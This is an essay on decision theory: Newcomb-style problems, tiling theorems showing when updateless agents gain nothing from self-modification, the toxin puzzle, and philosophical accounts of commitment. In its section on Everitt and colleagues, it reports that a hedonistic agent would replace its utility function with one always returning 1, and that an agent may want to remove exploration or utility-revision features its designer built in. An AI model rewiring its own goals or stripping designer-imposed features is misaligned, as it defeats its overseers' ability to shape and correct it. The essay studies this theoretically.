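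The four steps give a definite answer, at least if the predictor simulated you looking at the bomb. Let *D* be the amount of money whose loss you would consider exactly as bad as burning to death.

| Response to seeing the bomb | If the prediction is right | If the prediction is wrong (1 in 10^24) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty and costs nothing | You burn to death | *D* ÷ 10^24 |
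| Take Right | You see the bomb and pay $100 | Left is empty and costs nothing | Just under $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy as long as *D* is below about $10^26, a hundred trillion trillion dollars. For anyone who considers burning to death less bad than losing that sum, the prior favours a policy of taking Left even when the bomb is visible. Someone who considers it worse than losing any sum of money should take Right, so in that case the advice agrees with common sense.

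A commenter on MacAskill's post noticed that the case leaves open what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person sees an empty Left box, the predictor learns only that you take an empty box when you find one. A bomb in Left then means that she made her one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. Your response to the bomb had no influence on her, so a UDT agent takes Right like everyone else. The case is hard only if the simulated person also sees a bomb.

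MacAskill thinks that no sensible theory can recommend Left, regardless of what it would have been good to commit to beforehand. He appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each action should choose the action with the best outcome. You can see the bomb, so you know that Left leads to an agonizing death and Right to the loss of $100. The other outcomes in the table are no longer possible.

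Some of the horror may come from the stakes. One commenter imagined a button that pays $100 but has a one in 10^24 chance of burning the person who presses it to death, and guessed that most people wouldn't press it. They would be refusing the gamble itself, before seeing any bomb. Replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, as the commenter suggested, removes the horror but doesn't settle the dispute. A policy of taking Left would then cost a tiny fraction of a cent on average, but a person who sees the fine in Left can pay either $1,000 or $100, and the principle still implies that she should pay $100.

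Defenders of Left reject Guaranteed Payoffs. Demski compares MacAskill's objection to criticizing a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. An agent disposed to take Left has odds of a trillion trillion to one of saving $100, and MacAskill looks only at the case where it loses. Another commenter compared the objection to calling the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding it, and argued that the principle rules out attractive bets. Suppose a good predictor offers you two dollars to one on a fair coin, but will pay only if it predicts that you would pay when you lose. Once you have lost, your payoffs are certain, and Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to keep your dollar. The predictor foresees this and never pays you, so you miss a bet worth 50 cents on average.

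These comparisons leave out that the person in front of the bomb can still walk away for $100. The passengers can do nothing once the plane is falling, and the gambler cannot take back a bet after the dice have landed. Defenders would answer that a person who would walk away almost always ends up paying the $100, because the predictor foresees this. That is true of the policy, but MacAskill is asking about someone who already knows that the prediction went wrong or is about to.

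Demski also replies that every decision problem should come with a definite account of how agents get into it. That account supplies the prior by which the agent should be judged. Without the predictor, a bomb in one box and a $100 charge on the other would make an easy choice, and an FDT agent would take Right. On this view, MacAskill uses the predictor's error rate to set up the case but forbids the agent to use it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a defence published in July 2026, compares the dispute to the old one about paying blackmailers. A predictor that forecasts what people would do in situations they may never reach turns a decision problem into something like a game against another player. A strategy that does well in such a game can look irrational in the rare case where the other player acts unexpectedly.

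MacAskill instead judges agents and acts separately. He argues that in some cases the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, even though the right act at the moment of choice is to defect. Someone who takes this view of the bomb can sincerely wish he had bound himself to take Left, and still take Right. He never made that commitment and sees no reason to act as though he had, so he doesn't accept the advice "just do it" as a substitute for one.

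One commenter who otherwise favours UDT conceded part of this. If the simulated person sees a bomb and is conscious, you cannot tell whether you are that person or the real one. A commenter on the same page concluded that you are almost certainly the simulation and should take Left. But if you care only about yourself, you should take Right. If you are the simulation, you will vanish as soon as you choose, so the choice cannot matter to you, and if you are real, Left will burn you. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because its utilities apply to whole histories of the world and do not mark which person in them is "me". Someone objected that even a selfish person would prefer, before opening their eyes, to bind themselves to take Left. The commenter agreed, but did not know how to answer a selfish person who replied that they had made no binding commitment.

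## Proofs that self-modification adds nothing

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) can work out on the spot what it would have wanted to commit to, so it should gain nothing from a chance to commit early. Demski and colleagues try to prove this. They call their results mathematical sketches and hope that others will develop them. As far as they know, nobody had published such a theorem for UDT before.

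Such results are usually called tiling theorems. A way of choosing "tiles" if an agent using it has no reason to change it, so that it repeats from one moment to the next like tiles across a floor. Earlier work dealt with agents that act only on what they can formally prove, and it ran into Löb's theorem, which, roughly, prevents a consistent formal system from proving that its own proofs are reliable. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *The Blackmail Equation*, observed that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle. Demski and colleagues start from his observation. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify it when given the chance.

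### Wiring oneself to pay, or pretending to

Suppose an agent hears about counterfactual mugging in the morning, before Omega tosses the coin, and can rewire itself to hand over the $100 if Omega asks for it in the evening. Demski and colleagues call this a self-modifying action and pair it with a list of the responses it fixes. Here the list has one entry, "if Omega asks, pay". They assume that the rewiring is certain to work, and they exclude edits that depend on the existing policy, such as "do the opposite of whatever I was going to do".

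Wiring counts as a self-modifying action here even if the agent would have paid anyway. In that case, it would be only an idle edit under the earlier test, which compares what the agent would do with and without the event. The theorems cover wiring whether or not it changes what the agent would do.

For every self-modifying action, the agent can also choose a pretence, which looks the same from outside but changes nothing inside. A robot could move the soldering iron over its circuits in a way that no onlooker could tell from real soldering. With these pretences one can work out a policy's effective behaviour, which is what the agent outwardly does once the results of all its self-modifications are counted:

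1. Pick a self-modifying action in the policy and put its pretence in its place.
2. Overwrite the responses on that action's list with the ones it forces.
3. Leave every other response alone, and repeat until no self-modifying action remains.

If the policy is "wire, then refuse", the first step changes "wire" to "pretend to wire", and the second changes "refuse" to "pay", because the wiring would have overridden the refusal. The result is "pretend to wire, then pay". Under either policy, an onlooker would see the agent using a soldering iron in the morning and handing over $100 if Omega asks.

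| In the morning | If Omega asks | Effective behaviour | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | Refuse | Pretend, then pay | $4,950 |
| Wire | Pay | Pretend, then pay | $4,950 |
| Pretend | Pay | Pretend, then pay | $4,950 |
| Pretend | Refuse | Pretend, then refuse | $0 |
| Do nothing | Pay | Do nothing, then pay | $4,950 |
| Do nothing | Refuse | Do nothing, then refuse | $0 |

The first three policies have the same effective behaviour, so they must have the same value if only behaviour counts. "Do nothing, then pay" is worth $4,950 for a different reason. Omega ignores what the agent does in the morning.

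The procedure gives no definite answer in some decision problems. Suppose the agent could wire itself at nine o'clock to pay and at ten o'clock to refuse. In reality, the later wiring would override the earlier one and the agent would refuse. But the procedure does not take time into account, so its answer depends on which wiring one removes first. The answer is "refuse" if one starts with the nine o'clock wiring and "pay" if one starts with the ten o'clock wiring. Demski and colleagues exclude problems like this, along with those in which self-modifications trigger one another endlessly. They say they are not convinced that this is the best way to handle time.

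### A proof for version 1.1

The theorems need a fairness assumption, because a world could otherwise penalize every agent that doesn't modify itself. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk in another direction, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ rather than Python. Their first version of the assumption, Policy Fairness, requires that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility under the agent's prior.

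**Theorem 1.** Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

Let *m* be any policy that contains a self-modifying action, and let *e* be its effective behaviour, which is itself a policy.

```
(1)  eff(e) = e                              e contains no self-modifying action
(2)  eff(e) = eff(m)                         from (1), because e = eff(m)
(3)  E_p(u | π* = e) = E_p(u | π* = m)       from (2), by Policy Fairness
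```

So every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart without self-modification. UDT 1.1 compares all policies, including this counterpart, so it never finds a self-modifying policy that beats all the others.

The theorem allows ties, so a UDT 1.1 agent that is indifferent might still wire itself. A small cost can break the tie. If the solder costs a dollar, a convincing pretence uses the same amount of solder, but an agent that does nothing in the morning and pays when asked saves the dollar. The agent then strictly prefers not to wire itself.

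Much depends on whether the pretence is available. A person who can bind himself with a drug may be unable to fake taking it, and then his options don't include the counterpart policy. This makes no difference with Omega, because the person can skip the drug and still pay later. It could matter with someone who reacts to seeing him take the drug.

The theorem also evaluates everything by the agent's prior. MacAskill thinks an agent should choose by what it now knows, so he could accept the proof and still refuse to pay Omega. He would take it to show only that self-modifying and working out the decision later are equally good by a mistaken standard.

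Demski and colleagues object instead that UDT 1.1 chooses every response in one calculation, so no later decision remains for the agent to trust. Even if the agent repeats the calculation each time, it does no significant reasoning about other versions of itself. They want a theorem that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean Principle, which says a tiling result must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its later self will do. Such an agent has to base its trust on something more general, such as knowing how its later self makes decisions.

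### Trusting a choice that one cannot foresee

UDT 1.0 looks more suitable, since an agent using it picks one response at a time and may be unsure of the rest. But such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In the button experiment, it presses red twice because it expects to press red, although pressing green twice is the better policy. Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each response in that policy, rated on its own, must be at least as good as the agent's actual response. The button-presser violates this because it rates red above green at each press.

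**Theorem 2.** If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never rates a self-modifying action above everything else it could do.

To prove it, suppose that the agent strictly prefers wiring itself in the morning to everything else it could do then. Policy Fairness implies that the effective behaviour of its policy is just as good overall as the policy itself. Policy Coordination then implies that each response in that effective behaviour is at least as good as the agent's actual response. The morning response is to pretend, so pretending is at least as good as wiring, which contradicts the supposition.

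This does not satisfy Demski and colleagues either, since the agent now trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it believes its own decisions to be good. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, and their third theorem replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons. The new assumptions apply to any pair of situations, but they are easier to follow using the morning and evening of Omega's game as an example.

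- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action changes exactly one response. It cannot change its own entry in the policy, and the response it forces cannot be another self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Wiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to wire, on the supposition that the agent will respond in the evening as the wiring would have made it respond.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Consider the best pair of a morning response and an evening response. Now suppose only that the agent's evening response will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair", without saying which one that is. With the best morning response added, the agent must value this at least as highly as the best pair itself.
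- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the evening response with the highest rating by itself is also the evening half of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that in the evening it will give whichever response UDT 1.0 rates highest. It need not know which response that is.

**Theorem 3.** Under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

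V(*x*) is the average value, according to the prior, if the agent gives response *x* in the morning, and V(*x*, *y*) is the average value if it also gives response *y* in the evening. The morning response *x* can be anything except a self-modification, and the evening response *y* can be anything. "Max" means the highest value that the choices after it can produce.

```
V(wire)
  =  V(pretend, pay)                             Fine-Grained Fairness
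  ≤  max over x of V(x, pay)                     pretending is one choice of x
  ≤  max over x and y of V(x, y)                 paying is one choice of y
  ≤  max over x of V(x, evening half of          Faith in Joint Argmax
                        the best pair)
  =  max over x of V(x, whatever UDT 1.0 picks)  Action Coordination
  =  max over x of V(x)                          Knowledge of Decision Procedure
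```

The first line replaces the wiring with a pretence and a definite evening response. Limited Self-Modification allows this because the wiring affects only one later response. The next two lines hold for any agent, since adding options never lowers the value of the best one. In the fourth line, the agent supposes only a description of an evening response instead of a particular one. Action Coordination then lets it replace that description with "whatever UDT 1.0 picks". In the last line, the agent drops the supposition because it was already certain that it would do whatever UDT 1.0 picks. So wiring is worth no more than the best thing the agent could do in the morning without modifying itself. For an agent that is sure it would pay, every line equals $4,950.

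In an appendix, Demski and colleagues give an earlier version that replaces Action Coordination with a stricter condition. It requires that learning any one of an agent's other responses never changes which response is best here. A button-presser can do well and still fail this condition. If she thinks it only 20 per cent likely that she presses red on the other occasion, she values green at $8 and red at $1, so she presses green and collects her $10. But if she supposed that she had pressed red the first time, red would become the better choice for the second. She does satisfy the main text's version of Action Coordination, because green is both her own choice and part of the best pair of presses.

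### When one of the assumptions fails

Small changes to the story can make self-modification worth much more than staying unmodified. In each of these cases, at least one assumption of the third theorem is false.

| Case | Value of wiring | Best value without wiring | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega's game as described, agent sure to pay | $4,950 | $4,950 | None |
| Omega opens up the agent and pays on heads only if it finds the wire | $4,950 | $0 | Fine-Grained Fairness |
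| The agent thinks it 20 per cent likely that it will lose its nerve and refuse | $4,950 | $3,960 | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |
| The agent will follow UDT 1.0, but thinks it 20 per cent likely that its calculation will come out as "refuse" | $4,950 | $3,960 | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| Two buttons; the agent can wire its second press to green while pressing green now, and otherwise expects with probability 0.8 to press red then | $10 | $4 | Action Coordination |

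In the second case, an agent that pretends to rewire itself and then pays has the same effective behaviour as one that really rewires itself. But it receives nothing on heads and loses $100 on tails, so its policy is worth −$50. Fairness excludes players who reward rewiring they can verify.

The result is different when other players can only watch the agent. Suppose Omega pays $10,000 on heads if it sees the agent soldering. The best policy is to pretend to wire and refuse to pay, which is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, against $4,950 for really wiring. The fairness assumption holds here because the pretence fools Omega completely, and the theorem is right that wiring has no advantage.

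Fairness can also fail when nobody inspects anything, because it concerns the agent's own expectations. Suppose the agent has a colleague who thinks just as it does in the morning but very differently by the evening, and the agent gains if the colleague pays Omega too. If the agent wires itself, that is good evidence that the colleague does the same and so will pay. If the agent pretends and then pays, the colleague has probably pretended too, but may refuse in the evening. The agent's outward behaviour is the same in both cases, but it expects more from wiring. One can reply that the cases differ only in how the agent arrives at its behaviour, which a fairness assumption is meant to exclude. That seems reasonable when the two decisions are a few hours apart, but it is much harder to accept when they come from minds that have little in common.

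In both the third and fourth cases, the agent expects 0.8 × $4,950 = $3,960 if it leaves itself alone, assuming that its choice in the morning is no evidence about the evening. But the agents doubt different things. In the third case, the agent fears losing its nerve: it knows what UDT 1.0 would recommend but is unsure whether it will follow the recommendation. If that doubt rose from 20 per cent to certainty, it would be in the position of an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and knows it will refuse after tails, and the wiring would be worth the full $4,950. In the fourth case, the agent is sure it will follow the recommendation but has not yet worked out what it is. It may expect to run out of time in the evening, or to make a mistake.

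Limited Self-Modification excludes a large class of edits. For example, someone who makes himself more patient changes countless responses at once, so the third theorem does not apply to him. The first theorem does, because it compares whole policies and doesn't limit how many responses an edit may change. Demski and colleagues suspect that they could relax the restriction considerably, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent edit, so it cannot learn from experience how good the edit was.

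### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

Demski and colleagues regard Faith in Joint Argmax as a serious weakness. It allows the agent not to know what it will choose, but requires it to know or overestimate how good the choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean Principle. Allowing overestimates is also a problem, because an agent that greatly overrates its later calculations easily satisfies the assumption and would turn down a wiring it badly needed.

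A second weakness is that the agent must assign probabilities to the results of its own probability calculations. Demski and colleagues mention a framework by Christiano and others that handles such self-reference without contradiction, but no feasible computer could run it. They trace both weaknesses to computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not yet computed. They only conjecture that a version of UDT adapted to such uncertainty would tile.

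*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is a later attempt to fill the gap. The manuscript is unsigned and undated, cites work from September 2025, and shows no sign of peer review. Its first result is easy to check. Suppose Faith in Joint Argmax is off by at most ε, so that the agent may undervalue its unknown later choice by up to that much. Adding ε to the fourth line of the proof carries it unchanged through the remaining lines, so wiring can be better than the alternatives by at most ε. For the agent that is unsure of its evening calculation, ε is $4,950 − $3,960 = $990, which is exactly what the wiring is worth to it.

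The rest of the manuscript is more ambitious, and its claims need independent checking. It considers an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and improves its estimates from the results. The manuscript contains an argument that the advantage of self-modification, averaged over all rounds so far, shrinks towards zero. This average can shrink even if large errors never stop, provided they become rare enough. The argument still relies on Limited Self-Modification and a fairness assumption. It also requires either that the agent's response in one situation be no evidence about its response in the other, or that the agent commit itself to trying every combination of responses repeatedly. In the second case, the proof that the agent doesn't need to modify itself depends on a commitment to keep exploring. The argument doesn't help an agent that meets Omega only once, because that agent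 has no rounds to learn from.

### Agents that update as they go

The theorems above concern agents that choose by their prior. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that take account of everything they have observed. At each step, such an agent chooses an act in the world and the policy that will make its next choice. If it chooses the policy it already has, it does not modify itself. In a second version of the model, it chooses its next utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, and so changes its policy indirectly. The agent gets a score between 0 and 1 at each step, and a score *n* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*n*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The total therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

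Whether the agent has a reason to modify itself depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Kind of agent | Utility function it applies to later outcomes | Policy it expects to make later choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either its present or its later one | Wants a goal that it cannot fail to achieve |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Is indifferent, and may harm itself by accident |
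| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that submits its moves as text. A bug also lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent uses the command because it then expects the maximum total of 10, whatever happens on the board. The ignorant agent still scores the future by chess results but assumes it will keep choosing moves as it does now, so it is indifferent to using the command. The realistic agent foresees that the command would make it stop trying to win, which is a loss by its current utility function, so it doesn't use the command.

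The main theorem of Everitt and colleagues is that if a realistic agent begins with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimally by the original utility function. If a new policy would choose worse after some possible observation, it would have a lower expected value than the old one, because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero. An agent that maximizes expected value would therefore not adopt it. The same argument applies at each later step. Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it strictly gains by doing so. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues lets the agent break ties in any way.

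In Omega's game, an agent that updates on tails and refuses to pay is realistic if it foresees its refusal, and it has an excellent reason to wire itself in the morning. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes modification-independence. That assumption plays the role of fairness in this model. It lets what the agent observes depend on its acts in the world, but not on which policies it has adopted. Omega violates it, because its payment on heads depends on the policy the agent would have used on tails. The theorem also guarantees good choices only in situations the agent reaches, and allows a later policy to choose badly elsewhere. That is harmless in a world that responds only to acts, but in counterfactual mugging, how the agent would respond to a request that never comes can be worth $10,000.

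The theorem therefore comes close to proving the claim from the forum dispute about CDT that an ideal agent facing only "action-determined" problems never chooses to modify itself. The agent has to be ideal in a strict sense. Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer may build an agent to try things at random to learn about its surroundings, or to revise its utility function as it learns. A realistic agent may want to remove either feature, since each makes its later choices worse by its present standards.

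The result fails if the agent makes even small errors in maximizing. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose first choice may fall short of the best available total by up to ε. That choice can include adopting a bad policy for the distant future, because the agent discounts future losses by a factor of γ per step. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t* − 1) × δ at the start, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(*t* − 1). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the possible loss grows from 0.1 at the first step to about 0.74 at the twentieth. By the forty-fifth it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have gained from then on.

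This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would decline so badly. If an agent instead maximizes perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or too low a value of γ, the ability to modify itself does not make its losses grow over time. It never adopts a policy that it judges to be worse, so it stays about as wrong as it was at the start.

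## Agents that would choose differently when the time comes

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) may know on Monday what it will choose on Wednesday, expect to reason correctly then, and still want to prevent that choice. The same is true of an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) in some problems. For these agents, working out the decision on Wednesday can't replace fixing it on Monday, because by then they would choose differently.

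### Newcomb's problem with two days' notice

Suppose a program that follows CDT learns on Monday that it will face Newcomb's two boxes on Wednesday. It can rewrite its code on Monday so that it will take only the opaque box. The predictor is never wrong. Under CDT, the program's expected gain from rewriting itself depends on when the predictor makes its forecast.

| Day of the forecast | Program leaves itself alone | Program rewrites itself | Gain from rewriting |
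|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
| Sunday, if the million is in the box | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| Sunday, if the box is empty | $1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |

If the predictor makes its forecast on Tuesday, it examines the code as it stands after Monday, so rewriting the code on Monday causes the million to be there. If the forecast was made on Sunday, nothing the program does on Monday can affect the boxes. The program doesn't know which of the two Sunday rows it is in, but rewriting costs it $1,000 in both, so it leaves its code alone and takes both boxes on Wednesday. A predictor that never errs will have foreseen this, so the program gets $1,000.

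In the Tuesday case, the rewriting is a self-modification by the earlier test, because without it the program would take both boxes. Thinking on Wednesday could not have the same effect, because by then the program can't influence Tuesday's forecast any more than it can Sunday's.

The program can gain by rewriting itself even if the predictor is imperfect. If rewriting raises the probability that the million is in the box by *d*, the program gains 1,000,000*d* − 1,000 dollars on average, which is positive whenever *d* is above 0.001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, *d* is 0.98 and the average gain is $979,000.

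EDT agents don't need to rewrite themselves here, but they do when both boxes are transparent. On Monday an EDT agent has not yet seen the boxes, and rewriting itself would be good news about what they contain, even if the predictor made its forecast on Sunday. It would therefore accept the edit at any time before it sees the boxes, whereas a CDT agent would accept it only before the forecast.

If Omega were going to toss the coin and make its forecast on Tuesday, both kinds of agent would also rewrite themselves on Monday so that they would pay it.

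### Son of CDT

The agent that a CDT agent would turn itself into is usually called "Son of CDT". It takes one box if the edit that created it could have affected the prediction, and otherwise takes both. A prediction made after the edit can still be unaffected by it. Suppose the agent edits itself on Monday, and on Tuesday a predictor makes its forecast from a copy of the code it took on Sunday. The edit cannot affect that copy, so Son of CDT takes both boxes. Son of CDT could therefore get a million from one predictor and a thousand from another, even if both set out identical boxes and were equally accurate.

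Critics complain that Son of CDT is opaque, because predicting its choices requires working out what a CDT agent would have turned itself into at its first opportunity, and then how that new agent would reason. They also find it unmotivated, since philosophers have argued at length for choosing by causal effects, but hardly anyone has a comparable argument for choosing as a self-modified CDT agent would. Finally, they object that Son of CDT serves only the interests the agent had on Monday. If the agent already knew on Monday that Omega's coin had landed tails, Son of CDT refuses to pay, just as the original agent would have.

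One reply is that anyone who trusts a CDT agent's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself. The replacement needs no more study than any other consequence of those decisions, and anyone who doesn't trust the agent has a problem whether or not it replaces itself. This seems reasonable for someone building an agent, but it is less helpful to someone deciding how many boxes to take, because the answer then depends on the day the agent first had a chance to rewrite itself. For Son of CDT, at least, the early change clearly has effects, since moving it by two days can change the payoff by $999,000.

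### The toxin puzzle

A person who wants to become a one-boxer by Tuesday cannot edit her code and may only be able to resolve to take one box. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about whether a resolution is enough. It grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence, in which a government may want to intend to retaliate even though it would have no reason to do so if attacked.

In Kavka's puzzle, an eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. If you form the intention, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you can keep it even if you then change your mind and don't drink. Kavka excluded tricks such as side bets and hypnotists, which would be commitment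 devices.

Unlike Newcomb's predictor, which rewards a future act, the billionaire in the toxin puzzle rewards the intention to drink the toxin. Forming that intention would be extremely valuable if you could do it. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill for a day. You can already see tonight that you will reason this way tomorrow, and it is hard to intend to do something when you are sure you won't do it.

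By the earlier test, a resolution to drink is a self-modification only if it would lead you to drink. Someone who tells herself at midnight that she will drink, and then leaves the vial alone as she would have anyway, has not modified herself. She may have been sincere at midnight and changed her mind later, but she can't plan on that, because planning to change her mind is planning not to drink.

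### Carrying out a plan because it was worth adopting

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in the 1990s that you can rationally intend to drink the toxin, and should then drink it. He thought an agent should judge whole courses of action, and should carry out a plan it has adopted as long as doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Intending to drink and then drinking gets you a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than the nothing you get if you never intend to drink. You can see tonight that drinking will still pass this test tomorrow, so you can intend to drink.

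Gauthier's test supports taking one box, because a one-boxer ends up with a million dollars and would otherwise have had a thousand. But an agent that pays Omega on tails is $100 worse off than if it had never planned to pay, so the test doesn't require it to carry out the plan. Omega would foresee this and pay nothing on heads. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays, because it follows its policy regardless of how the policy has turned out.

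In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen contrasted "sophisticated" agents with "resolute" ones. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and chooses the best plan it will then be willing to complete. It gives up the billionaire's million unless it can buy a device that will make it drink. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best overall and carries it out. McClennen's argument for resoluteness is pragmatic. If a sophisticated agent could get the million by paying $10,000 to post a bond, a resolute agent would get the same million and the same illness and keep the $10,000.

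For McClennen's agent, adopting the plan changes what it later has reason to do. If it had never considered the billionaire's offer, it would have no reason to drink a toxin that somebody put in front of it.

The obvious reply is that an agent can revoke a decision as easily as it made it. *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* (Ferrero, 2006) illustrates this with Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved never to gamble again. When he next has the opportunity, he finds that the resolution has become a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing. He isn't weak-willed, and any past resolution would seem equally powerless to him. McClennen himself admitted in 1997 that being resolute seems to leave an agent free to undo one act of will with another.

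The reply is weaker than it seems, because an agent that can revoke a decision may still not do so. A program that returns stored answers might also contain an instruction to delete them, but storing an answer would still change what the program does as long as that instruction never ran. Similarly, the gambler's resolution may lead him to walk past a table where he would otherwise have sat down. But a resolution does not keep an agent from finding good reasons to abandon it. If you reconsider in the afternoon, and count only the consequences you can still affect, you will find a good reason not to drink the toxin.

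### Guiding without forcing

Ferrero thinks it is a mistake to picture a decision as a rope tied in thought. His example is a philosopher who will lecture tomorrow on intentional action and realizes that spilling some ink would make her point very well. She could take a pill today that will give her convulsions beside the inkpot, hire someone to kill her if she fails to spill the ink (a commitment device), or simply decide to spill it. With the pill, she makes no choice tomorrow. With the hired killer, she does choose, but for a reason unrelated to the lecture. If she has only decided, she spills the ink because she still thinks it is a good way to make her point.

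He then supposes that every relevant consideration is obvious to her whenever she thinks about it. She works out the answer again each time, and today's decision doesn't influence tomorrow's. She can still be confident that she will spill the ink, and could sensibly leave her best jacket at home. She relies on her reasons staying the same and on her ability to recognize them. The nurse who refuses to swap shifts is in much the same position. On this account, a genuine decision may have no effect on what the agent later does.

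Ferrero also argues that a decision doesn't normally work by adding a new reason. If the original case for spilling the ink still holds, the extra reason is unnecessary. If it no longer holds, the extra reason would push her to do something she now has no other reason to do. This argument is close to DiGiovanni's dilemma about intentions.

A past decision can still guide a person who remembers it. According to Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, it normally gives her a reason to set other considerations aside and act without deliberating again. He attaches conditions to this:

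- She was competent to decide at the time.
- She decided from the point of view that she has now, with the same basic concerns and values.
- She is in no better position to deliberate now than she was then.
- She would reach the same conclusion now if she deliberated afresh under conditions as good as the earlier ones.

A CDT agent standing in front of the boxes fails the last condition. If it thinks the choice through again, it takes both boxes, however much time and information it has. A decision of this kind guides only agents that would reach the same decision themselves, given enough time and information, so it can't turn a CDT agent into a one-boxer.

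Ferrero leaves the toxin puzzle open for a similar reason. If standard theories of rationality are right, your reason for drinking disappears once you have the money, so you cannot genuinely decide tonight to drink. If those theories are wrong and the reason persists, you can. We therefore have to settle whether drinking is rational before we can say whether the decision is possible.

### When Ulysses needs ropes

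Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, gives decisions a larger role. In his example, Ulysses works in an office in Troy and is walking home to Penelope, who is waiting with dinner. On the way he has to pass a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will invite him in. Before he reaches it, he would rather go home. How he should deal with the bar depends on how he expects to think when he gets there.

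| What Ulysses expects outside the bar | What he needs |
|---|---|
| He will still prefer to go home | Nothing |
| He will prefer the bar, and has reason to distrust that judgement | A decision |
| He will be unable to act on his own best judgement | An outward measure, such as another route |

The middle row is controversial. Verbeek attributes to Jon Elster the view that a rational person does whatever he prefers at the moment of choice, so Ulysses must put the bar out of reach. Verbeek replies that Ulysses has better grounds for trusting his present judgement than the one he will make in a hurry, with his friends calling, so he has a reason to settle the matter now. He already expects his preference to change, so when it does he learns nothing new and has no reason to reopen the question.

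Expecting a change of preference is not enough reason to commit oneself in advance. Verbeek imagines Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting but expects his preferences to change, as he has seen happen to older boys. Mark has no reason to think that his later judgement will be worse. What is good for him will really have changed, so he should not commit himself to a life without girls.

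Verbeek also rejects the idea that a decision removes the other options. If deciding to go home made it impossible to enter the bar, anyone could cure weakness of will by deciding to do the right thing. It would also make no sense to blame Ulysses for going in after he had decided not to. The decision has to give him a reason to go home, but one he can still ignore.

In another of his examples, a decision creates a reason that was not there before. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and to Jane on tails. The coin lands tails, and now it is only fair that Jane gets the treat. If the mother had assigned the sides the other way round, the same toss would have made it fair to give the treat to Peter. Her decision is an event with effects in a very strong sense, because if she forgot which assignment she had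 chosen, she could not work it out later. Nothing favoured either assignment before the toss.

Any of this seems unlikely to help a CDT agent, which has no tie to break and isn't drunk, hurried or tempted. By its own standard, it judges as well on Wednesday as on Monday. The toxin case is a little less clear. A plan that stands until something new turns up would seem to require you to drink the toxin, since the money arrived just as you expected. But Verbeek bases the stability of such plans on the danger of last-minute mistakes, and refusing to make yourself ill for nothing does not look like a mistake. An agent that expects to reason well and still refuse needs a way to bind itself in advance.

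### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Some philosophers have tried to do without precommitment by changing the standard for the later choice. Their discussion goes back to a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but she will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Taking any particular piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. If she decides about each piece separately, she takes them all and is expelled.

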